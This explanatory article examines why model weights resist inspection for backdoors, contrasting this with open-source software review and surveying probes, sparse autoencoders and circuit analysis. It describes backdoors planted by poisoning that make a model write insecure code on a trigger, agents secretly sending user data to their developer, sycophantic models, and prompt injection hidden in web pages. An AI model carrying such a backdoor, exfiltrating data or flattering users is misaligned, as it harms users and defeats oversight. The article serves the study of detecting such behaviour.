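# Why neural network weights are hard to inspect for backdoors or verify, and what that means for open release

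## What are model weights, and why do people expect publishing them to improve security?

Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. A developer sets them by training the network on data, and they then stay fixed until someone trains it further. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others post them on the internet, where anyone can download, run and alter them. People who favour publishing weights give reasons including competition, scientific research, independence from a few large companies, and security. The security argument rests mostly on an analogy with open-source software, where outsiders can read a program's code, find its flaws and check that nobody has slipped in something malicious.

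### From a file of numbers to a sentence

A weight file has a simple structure. One common format is *safetensors*, from Hugging Face, the company that runs a central public repository of models. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. One array in the documentation's example has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or just over a million numbers. A large language model has many such arrays and billions of numbers in all. An array's name may show which part of the network it belongs to, but the format includes no description of what each number is for.

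The file also contains no program. *Safetensors*, a description of the format from the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch, explains that loading such a file cannot run code on the user's machine, whereas loading a file in the older "pickle" format could. This protects users from malicious code in the model file, but it does not affect how the model behaves when someone runs it.

To run it, separate software feeds an input through the network layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −0.2. The sum is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the unit passes on 0.4. With −0.4 as the second weight the sum would be −0.2, and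 the unit would pass on zero. For a whole layer the same operation is

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W an array of weights, b a further list of weights that the layer adds on, and f the nonlinear function. The function f looks like a detail but the network depends on it. Without it, multiplying by one array and then by another would amount to multiplying once by a single combined array, and stacking layers would gain nothing.

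A language model applies this arithmetic to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers looked up in one of the weight arrays. The layers then transform these lists. At certain steps, they also mix information from earlier tokens into each token's list, in proportions computed using the weights. At the end, one more multiplication produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

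The intermediate values a network computes as it processes an input are called activations. The weights are stored in the model file and stay the same for every input, but activations exist only while the network runs and change with each input, so someone who inspects only the file never sees them.

The weights typically start as random numbers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the training text and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers write the training code and select the data, but they don't choose the individual weights.

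### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers several kinds of release. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from ETH Zurich, sorts models by whether the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the "pipeline", meaning the code and documentation for turning data into a finished model. As of October 2026, it lists Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family as closed, which means users send queries to the company's servers and get answers back. DeepSeek V4 is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, but the company does not publish the training data or pipeline. The OLMo series from the research institute Ai2 and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 are fully open, with all three parts public. A few models fall in between, such as Spain's ALIA, which comes with its weights and pipeline but not its data.

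Even a fully open model may not come with all of its training data. Zingg and colleagues count a model as fully open if its developer releases a large share of the data, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 qualifies although NVIDIA lacks the rights to redistribute some of what it used. Developers of fully open models also often train them on text generated by a less open model, so a model can have an opaque component even when all its files are public.

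Most models called open are only open-weight. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to calling them "open source", since nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch without its training code and data. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, nevertheless count a model as open if its weights are published, because the developer then loses exclusive control. It can no longer recall the model and can hardly enforce limits on its use. Published weights also let outside researchers, auditors and journalists examine the model more deeply than they could from its answers alone. Kapoor and colleagues caution, however, that published weights don't guarantee that anyone will scrutinize the model, and don't by themselves disclose what data went into it.

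### Many eyes on source code

The many-eyes argument is that software becomes safer when many independent people can examine it. Its best-known wording comes from the programmer Eric S. Raymond. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), he tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built in public with very frequent releases, had so few bugs. His answer was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

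The reasoning behind the slogan is that each additional user stresses the program in a slightly different way, so more faults come to light. Each additional developer brings different skills, so a fault that baffles one person is more likely to be obvious to another. People can also hunt for bugs in parallel with little coordination. Torvalds added a correction that Raymond took seriously. He said that one person usually finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

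Inspection works only if reviewers can understand what they are examining. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read and maintain, using names and structure that indicate what each part does. A reviewer who finds a line that sends a password to an unknown address can see that something is wrong without running the program.

Reading source code is of little use, though, if people run a different program. Users mostly run a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces from the source code. A dishonest supplier could publish clean source code and ship a binary with something extra in it. Reproducible builds let users detect this. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), requires that any party with the same source code can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the result. According to Reproducible Builds, a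 project that promotes the practice, developers first have to make the build deterministic, for example by keeping the current date and time out of it. They then record or fix the tools and build environment, and give users a way to recreate that environment and compare results. If even one bit differs, users have reason to be suspicious. No comparable check currently exists for training a large model, because a second run on the same data will almost certainly produce different weights.

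Software is also easy to repair. Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for bug fixes in general, and 59% of the security fixes stayed within a single function, a self-contained block of the program. By the study's conservative estimate, about 7% of the security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. But a developer can usually see which lines are at fault, change them and send out an update, and everyone who installs it is better protected.

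Open code still isn't safe by default. Li and Paxson found that a third of the vulnerabilities in their sample had been present for more than three years, and one, in the authentication system Kerberos, for 21. Their method gives only a lower bound on a flaw's age. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) directly estimated the average at about four years, with roughly two for the Chromium browser and seven for OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. When the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL came to light in 2014, millions of websites depended on the library and plenty of people could have inspected its code, but the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux*, a post from April 2014, said "What matters is that people really look", and that they should use automated analysis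 tools as well as reading the code themselves.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have patched both. One can read these cases as a failure of many eyes, which missed the flaws for years, or as a late success, since an outsider found them in public code and the repairs followed. Either way, finding the flaws took a capable reader. Zingg and colleagues also point to earlier empirical work that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. So even in software, the benefit that people hope to get from publishing model weights is real but conditional.

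### Backdoors and the people who might plant them

Raymond was writing about accidental flaws, but much of the worry about models concerns deliberate sabotage, particularly backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a circumstance such as a date. For example, a model with a backdoor might normally write sound code but leave a security hole when a request contains a certain phrase. One way to create a backdoor is poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data that teach the model the unwanted behaviour.

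A backdoor weakens the part of the many-eyes argument that relies on having many users. Users find ordinary bugs because someone eventually triggers them, but an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type, so a million users may notice nothing. Reviewers of software could still read the malicious lines in the source code, whereas reviewers of a model have only the weights to examine.

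How much an inspector can do therefore depends on access. Customers of a closed model get black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read the answers. They can try prompts, rerun benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and compare answers over time to see whether the company has swapped the model for another. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so an inspector can run all the same tests and also compute statistics on the weights or watch the activations while the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, including attackers.

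Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries, and openness affects each of them differently. A malicious user can influence the model only through its inputs. He may try to persuade it to give instructions for a weapon, or hide commands on a web page so that somebody else's AI shopping assistant buys the more expensive product. An outside poisoner posts harmful material where developers are likely to collect training data, or tampers with a published model's weights and passes the result off as the original. Downloaders can detect the tampered copy by comparing its hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, with that of the genuine release. This check can't detect poisoning if the genuine release was itself trained on poisoned web pages.

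The insider works for the developer and has to get past its code reviews and data audits. An engineer might add training examples that make the model more likely to write insecure code. The fourth attacker is the developer itself, which has full control over the data, pipeline and weights. It could release an agent, a model that acts on a user's computer, that secretly sends the user's private data back to the developer. All four attackers have counterparts in ordinary software, where the developer's counterpart is a dishonest vendor. Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing source code can help against all four in software, but they deny that publishing a language model's weights does the same. Their paper contains no new experiments, so its argument is only as strong as the earlier findings it relies on, several of which are about what today's tools cannot yet do.

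An inspector who has the weights and faces adversaries like these might have three different aims. The broadest is to understand how the weights produce the model's behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. A narrower aim is to find hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor. This may be possible without understanding much of the rest of the model, as a metal detector can find a knife without identifying anything else in the bag. The third aim is to prove that a given behaviour is absent. A search that finds nothing does not prove this, because the inspector may have tried the wrong inputs. A proof needs a precise statement of what the model must never do and a mathematical argument that covers every input in a stated set.

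## Why can a network's behaviour not be read off its weights?

Weights are hard to read partly because training adjusts them only to reduce the network's error, not to make them understandable to people. A specialist shown the weights −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191, the examples in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026), would struggle to say what sort of model they came from, let alone what it did.

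A single weight also means little on its own. It sets how strongly one activation affects a later one, and Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that nobody can understand a weight without knowing what both activations represent. Suppose a weight of −0.18 connects one neuron (a unit in a layer) to another. If the first neuron responds to snow and the second to beaches, the negative weight makes sense, because snow is evidence against a beach.

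### Neurons with several meanings

Weights would be much easier to read if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite neurons that respond to curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, but add that neurons this specific seem to be rare in large language models. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two from the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 reacted strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

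*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, as widespread in language models. One such neuron, number 1929, responds to both lipstick and wild boars, so an inspector can't attach one meaning to a weight leading out of it. A network may also represent one concept as a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron shows whether the concept is present.

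### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers had speculated about superposition before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to analyse fully.

The activations of a two-neuron layer form a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. A feature can be a direction on that plane, drawn as an arrow from the origin. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the feature is present. Two arrows at right angles don't interfere, because moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. A plane has room for only two such arrows, so two neurons can hold only two features without interference.

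Five features fit if the arrows stand 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon, but now they overlap. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and arrows two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. Each feature that is present therefore also changes the readings for the others:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
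| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.31 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero. When only feature 1 is present, only its reading stays above zero, which is correct. The result is also correct when features 1 and 2 are present. But when features 1 and 3 are present, both of their readings drop to zero, and the only reading above zero is for feature 2, which is absent.

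So this packing does more harm the more often features occur together. If each of the five is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. If each is present in 10% of inputs, the figure is about 8%, and at 1% it is 0.1%. When features are rare, a network does better by representing all five with a little noise than by representing only two without noise.

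Elhage and colleagues did not place the arrows by hand. They trained a small network to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the model as

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the strengths of the features, x holds the two activations, W is an array with one column for each arrow, b is a list of offsets (−0.31 in the example), and f′ is the network's reconstruction of f. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were common, the trained network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% all five appeared, as a pentagon.

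The pentagon also explains polysemantic neurons. The first neuron's row in W is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, so that neuron responds to all five features. Four of the five features involve both neurons. Someone who opened the file would find ten unlabelled numbers like these.

Larger layers can represent far more features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the capacity stays exponential even if later layers must be able to pick out each feature with a simple weighted sum. This result concerns what networks could store, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy models carry over to real networks. If they do carry over, backdoors would be harder to find. According to *From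 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the easiest to pack into shared dimensions, and an attacker chooses a trigger because it is rare.

### Are features really directions?

All of this assumes that a feature is a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from lists of numbers that stand for words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if the network had a direction for gender. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the results depend heavily on the test. One set of these lists, GloVe, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

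Researchers trained a language model on records of moves in the board game Othello, then looked for the state of the board in its activations using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property. Probes that looked for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes looked instead for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did store the board linearly, as directions in its activations, but the first results might have suggested otherwise because the researchers had looked for the wrong concept. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for in a much larger model could easily look for the wrong concept too.

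Some features don't seem to be single directions. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in models doing addition. Another study found directions for relations that appear often in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim, that all features are linear directions, is "almost certainly false" for language models, although many features are close enough to linear for the idea to be useful. Lee and colleagues argue that the weaker claim, that some features are linear, is not very informative because it is hard to refute. Evidence from one model also may not hold for another.

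So tools that look for directions can find a good deal, but they are not guaranteed to find everything. These tools include sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many features. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the output of a sparse autoencoder describes an approximate stand-in for the model.

### Many files, one function

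The same behaviour can come from very different sets of weights. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, moving their incoming and outgoing weights along with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of four neurons can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 24 files for the same function. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the number of orders has more than 2,500 digits.

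ReLU neurons also allow rescaling. The neuron with the weights 0.5 and −0.2 in the earlier example passed on 0.4. Multiplying both weights by ten makes it pass on 4, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten then gives the next layer the same contribution as before. This works for any positive factor α, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), as long as the neuron's offset is scaled too. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as any change of the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Some networks have other symmetries too. Elhage and colleagues note that in layers without a function like ReLU, one can mix all the dimensions together and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights.

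The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An inspector could deal with reordering and rescaling by sorting the neurons and fixing a common scale before comparing two files. Networks whose structure differs are much harder to compare. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function as co-NP-complete. A single input on which they disagree proves that they differ, but nobody knows an efficient general method for confirming that they agree on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Two weight files can differ in nearly every number and still be the same model for practical purposes, whereas a single differing bit between reproducible software builds is a reason for suspicion.

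### Why a fault has no line number

A circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, is the nearest thing in a network to the faulty lines of a program. But networks that behave identically can have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that track, without error, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. To find which neurons carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of a set of neurons with those from another input and checked whether the network's answer changed accordingly. The smallest set for which this worked over 90% of the time had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

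A single network can also have several circuits for the same task, so the question of which part is responsible can have many correct answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in small networks, the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with network size. Most methods for finding circuits explain why the model produced one particular token, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But a fault such as inserting a security hole may span hundreds of tokens.

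Some faults are nonetheless fairly concentrated in a small part of the network. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it hit its length limit. iXBT's *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, says Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19. Astra changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, and the share of answers to a mathematics test that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

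This is the closest thing to a line number so far, but finding it took more than reading the weights. Astra could also run Qwen on practice problems while it searched, and the "line" consisted of 131,072 numbers, far more than the handful of lines in a typical software fix. The approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself but made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra that had no single local cause. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese report, Astra raised Gemma's score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

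### The comparison with a compiled program

The absence of readable code can't be the whole explanation, because people find flaws in software without its source code. Security analysts also take binaries apart to study malware, even though compiling source code into a binary discards most of the names and all the comments. Olah suggests thinking of weights as a binary too, with the network's architecture as the machine that runs it and the activations as its memory.

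Analysts of binaries have an advantage, however, because software can easily turn a binary into assembly, a list of its instructions, and the processor's manual defines what each instruction does. *Making Meaning from Binaries* (Dautenhahn, 2025) shows a listing whose instructions reserve eight bytes of memory, release them, and then read from the released address. An analyst can spot this well-known type of bug without knowing what the program is for. The analyst still has to reconstruct the program's functions, data types and variables from these instructions.

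A network's operations also have fixed meanings, but nearly all of them just multiply, add or apply a simple function. An analyst who knows them still knows almost nothing about what a particular network does, because networks differ in their weights. A network's memory is also harder to divide up. Olah notes that most bytes in a computer's memory represent one thing, which helps an analyst split it into variables. Polysemantic neurons are more like memory in which each location holds parts of several unrelated variables.

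Olah does not think this makes the task hopeless, because operating systems are enormous too and people have often come to understand them. He thinks it is worth trying because nobody can test a model on every input, while the weights are a finite description of what it does on all of them. If people could read that description, they could find a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Olah expects reading the weights to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

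### How hard is it in principle?

Computer scientists can estimate the difficulty from how the work grows with the size of the network. One obvious approach is to try every possible circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 components in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so 50 components give more than a quadrillion.

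*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. It studies the problem of finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that gives the same output as the whole network. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete, so a proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem falls in a class that is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input. Using a shallower network or accepting a circuit close to the smallest does not remove the difficulty.

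Adolfi and colleagues also found some tasks that an algorithm can do efficiently. It can find all neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on one input and contains at least one neuron the circuit can't do without, though many of the others may be superfluous. They suspect that existing tools mostly find circuits of this looser type, which would explain why some explanations fit the inputs researchers tested them on but fail on others. This failure matters for backdoors because the tests will almost certainly not include the trigger.

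These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to analyse. Programs that solve other NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that their techniques can be applied to some circuit problems. But they also think the evidence so far weighs against trained networks being easy to analyse in general. The proofs cover simple fully connected networks, which also form part of the transformers used in today's language models.

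### Can a language model read the weights?

Another model may be able to read weights that people can't. The MIT researchers gave Astra the raw weights of four small networks that had learned to play video games, and told it which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of the work, reports that Astra correctly identified the games as Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway without running the networks or seeing a list of candidates. So weights are not completely opaque, at least in small networks whose inputs have known meanings.

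In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) removed most of those clues. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave every number to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as text. The model calculated from stored statistics that one network had stopped after about three training updates. It also recognised, with 90% confidence, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photos of animals and vehicles.

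But Claude gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook an almost perfect classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photos. Ahmed then scrambled the numbers within each array of the CIFAR-10 network, which destroyed its ability to classify anything. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence. In another test, Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude found the new grouping in the weights, but named the classes in their usual order and got them wrong. Ahmed found no sign that Claude had traced the computation from input to output, and concludes that it combined local arithmetic with its memory of famous datasets.

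Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and did not test Astra, which may be better at this. But Astra also seems to struggle with larger networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457, and large language models have billions. In the MIT experiment most like a safety audit, Astra had to say which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whatever the user thinks. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how they combine information from different tokens as they run, it picked correctly in all three pairs.

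## How much can interpretability tools recover?

Researchers, like Astra in the sycophancy test, usually learn more by watching a model run than by studying its weights alone. They choose inputs, record the activations, and use a tool to turn them into something a person can read. The results therefore cover only the inputs they ran.

### Probes

The simplest tool is the probe. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts, run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe then computes

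p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list with one weight for each of them, b an offset, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. Researchers then check the probe on new prompts, ideally of a different kind from those in training.

Probes can be very accurate. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one to detect harmful intent, using the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. They tested it on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

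But building a probe takes examples of the property, and someone searching for an unknown backdoor usually has none.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such examples. It learns a large set of features from the activations themselves, using two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list f, which gives the strength of each feature. The second step adds up the features' directions, in proportion to their strengths, to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. The directions are the columns of W₂, like the five arrows of the pentagon. Training adjusts the arrays to minimise

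‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. Minimizing it makes the autoencoder keep information. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations from thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

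Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this kind of penalty has side effects. For example, suppose that only one feature is present, its true strength is 2, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.4. If the autoencoder records the strength as f, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8. The autoencoder therefore minimizes its loss by understating the feature's strength by 10%.

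Some newer designs penalise the number of active features instead. Smith and colleagues note that this controls only the average number, so a few features can still fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these often seem to have no clear meaning.

The features come without names, so researchers usually give a language model passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to. To check the description, they have a model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages, then compare the predictions with the real activations. A good average score across features can still be misleading, because an autoencoder could have thousands of easy-to-describe features that each respond to one pair of words, while a few unintelligible features do nearly all the reconstruction.

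The reconstruction also loses information that the model uses. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studies the error in the reconstruction, and notes that the model predicts text less well when researchers replace its activations with the reconstruction. Searching for a better combination of the existing features only slightly reduced the part of the error that no weighted sum of the activations can account for. In the DeepMind experiment, probes trained on the reconstruction did almost as well as ordinary probes on familiar kinds of prompt, but scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar kinds, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

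The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Two inspectors who each train an autoencoder on the same model could therefore get rather different lists of features.

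In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and groups of them often cover the same few dimensions in every run, though these dimensions are divided differently among the features each time. But the unstable features mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. A backdoor's trigger may be a pattern of this kind, so the least reproducible features could be the ones an inspector most needs.

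Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare these results with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial data from features they had chosen. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to split into features, but the result shows that an autoencoder can train successfully and still miss most of the features in its data.

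Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were useful despite these flaws. They expected a probe using only a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. However, a probe using the single best feature failed to fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

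As a result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study from the same year, also found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

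These comparisons measure how well autoencoders find something that researchers have already defined. One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that second study, wrote that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features. The DeepMind team discovered a flaw in its data this way. Only its harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the best features for separating them from the harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. The team corrected the data before training its probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too. Still, an unknown backdoor is more like an unexpected flaw than a concept for which researchers already have examples.

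### Tracing and testing one answer

An attribution graph is meant to show how the model got from a prompt to one particular answer, which a list of active features doesn't explain. Researchers run the model on the prompt, split its activations into features, and estimate how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one. If a feature has strength 2, and each unit of it adds 0.4 to a later feature, it contributes 0.8. They draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows between them. According to *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Hugging Face's website, Anthropic's earlier circuit-tracing study followed multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and the handling of several languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

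The graph inherits the faults of the features it uses. If an autoencoder has missed something, the graph can't show it as a named step. The contributions are also approximations that hold for one prompt, so a different prompt needs a new graph.

Researchers test such an explanation by changing a feature while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. A probe can't provide this evidence, because it may detect information that the model holds but doesn't use.

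Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many tests of this kind on Anthropic's models. They first built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affected the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives an array J, and the lens computes

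scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the list, W_U is the array the model itself uses to score the words in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

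Those are strong results for a tool that works with single words, but three in ten swaps failed even in the better cases. Swaps tended to fail when the concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. One possible reason is that the model represents some concepts in ways that don't match any single word in its vocabulary.

A swap that doesn't change the model's output can also mislead an inspector. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage, so it must have used information about the language that took a route the swap didn't affect. An inspector who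 tested only the continuation might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use information about the language.

### Describing activations in words

Single words can't express how ideas relate to each other. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes whole paragraphs instead. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation ĥ is close to the original h. The researchers measure success as

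fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

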